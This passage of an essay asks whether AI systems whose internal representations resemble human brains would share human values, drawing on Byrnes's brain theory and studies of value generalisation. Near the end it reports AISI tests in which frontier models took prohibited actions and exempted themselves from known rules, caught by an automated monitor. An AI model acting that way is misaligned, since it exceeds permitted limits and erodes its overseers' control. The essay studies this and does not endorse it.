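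Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, similarly distinguish moral competence, the understanding of human values, from moral agency, which also involves intentions and moral decisions. They argue that AI systems need to understand values, intentions and the effects of actions to recognise when human values are at risk. But they add that a system that understands all three could still be misaligned if it ranked values differently or intended to do harm.

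### Where human motives come from

Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks that human brains, like the two artificial agents, largely separate knowledge from motivation. Byrnes (2026), in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up over 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. It starts out with no knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains innate reactions and drives and sends the learning subsystem signals such as rewards.

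In Byrnes's view, the human cortex and the squirrel cortex run broadly similar learning algorithms but receive different rewards. Byrnes gives the deliberately oversimplified example of a human brainstem that rewards high social status and a squirrel brainstem that rewards burying nuts. Byrnes traces the desire to behave ethically to innate social drives, such as those behind sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness. The main evidence is that some people seem to lack these drives. According to Byrnes, high-functioning sociopaths can correctly answer questions about what is honourable or just but are not motivated by the answers.

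If Byrnes is right, most of the brain matches in this field involve the wrong part of the brain to support conclusions about values. The recordings came mainly from visual, auditory and language areas of the cortex and from the entorhinal cortex, which all belong to the learning subsystem. A network could match all of these recordings and still have no counterpart to the drives that make people care about each other. Byrnes expects developers to build systems without these drives by default, because intelligence doesn't require them and nobody knows exactly how they work.

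This is a theory about the whole brain, and parts of it are speculative. Some of the evidence about sociopaths comes from Byrnes's acquaintance with a few of them. The argument is about future AI systems that learn as the brain does, with an explicit reward function. Byrnes's announcement of the revised series, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, distinguishes these systems from today's language models. A language model first learns to predict text written by people who have social drives, so it may pick up some humanlike tendencies without having those drives.

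The two subsystems may also be less independent than the argument requires. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives a favourable account of Byrnes's theory, and its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. If these signals shape what the cortex learns to represent, an AI system might need similar signals to match a human cortex closely enough, and those signals might give it some human motives. None of the matches measured so far is close enough to test this. Mineault and colleagues' roadmap treats inferring the brain's training objectives as a separate project from fine-tuning on brain data, which fits the view that such fine-tuning does not automatically recover those objectives.

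Ordinary disagreement between people supports the same conclusion as Byrnes's theory, without depending on it. Any two people's brains are far more like each other than like any current network, yet people disagree about punishment, loyalty and what they owe to strangers. Khamassi and colleagues report a remark by the philosopher Kathinka Evers that people are very good at interpreting human dignity as something that only one ethnic group has. People who do this have the concept of dignity but apply it only to some people. Their brains may differ from other people's in some relevant detail, but matching a network to the average of many brains would not reveal whose values it would share. Muttenthaler and colleagues count the choice of whom to match among the risks of making AI more humanlike. Wynn and colleagues averaged the ratings of English-speaking internet users in the United States,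 which removed most of this disagreement before the ratings reached the agent.

### How trained values spread

In the two-agent example, the weights have no effect on the representation, but in a trained network each influences the other. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that a system's initial representations constrain what it learns to do, and that this learning changes its representations. They still conclude that similar representations are neither necessary for similar behaviour nor a guarantee of it.

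There is now some direct evidence of this influence in language models. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used 66 values from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its models. They trained separate copies of four language models to follow one value each, then tested all the copies in situations where two values conflict. If training on one value reduced how often a model acted against another from 40% of cases to 20%, they scored the effect as 0.5, because the training had closed half of the gap to never acting against that value.

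To represent a value, Liu and colleagues took the model's average activity for responses that support the value and subtracted its average activity for responses that oppose it. The more similar two values were by this kind of measure, the more training on one tended to strengthen the other, with a correlation of about 0.45 for the best methods. The similarity of the values' written descriptions barely predicted this effect (0.05). The arrangement of the values was also much the same across models and training methods, with an average correlation of 0.84.

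This supports an important part of the hopeful case, because the way a model represents values partly predicts how it will generalise from training on them. But Liu and colleagues compared models with each other, not with people, so it remains unknown whether a more humanlike arrangement would make values spread in ways that people expect. Values can also spread in unwelcome ways, as in a study they cite where training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. The values still came from the training data, since copies that started with the same representations ended up favouring different things.

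### Knowing a rule and breaking it

Different models increasingly represent the same things as related, but they match much less on how closely related those things are. If this convergence produced shared values, one might expect leading models to behave alike when they have an opportunity to cheat. To test this, researchers would have to measure representations and conduct in the same models. If models with similar representations cheated at very different rates, similar representations would not be enough to produce similar conduct.

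Simpler evidence comes from tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which models broke rules they knew. AISI classified an action as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope of a task or broke an explicit rule, and no model had been told to cheat. An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions, and AISI treats its counts as minimum estimates because the monitor may have missed some cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in hacking exercises and then took them anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. These models had already identified the rules they were breaking, so better representations of the rules would probably not have prevented this.

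A humanlike representation could therefore make human values easier to learn, and make a system that has learned them more likely to apply them sensibly in new situations. Whether a learner adopts those values depends on other factors, such as rewards, other training or, in people, innate drives. To test this with Wynn and colleagues' method, researchers could train agents with more and less humanlike similarities, give half of each group the human moral ratings and the other half the same ratings reversed, and count the harmful choices on new actions. If the formula is right, the more humanlike agents will make the fewest harmful choices with the real ratings and the most with the reversed ones.
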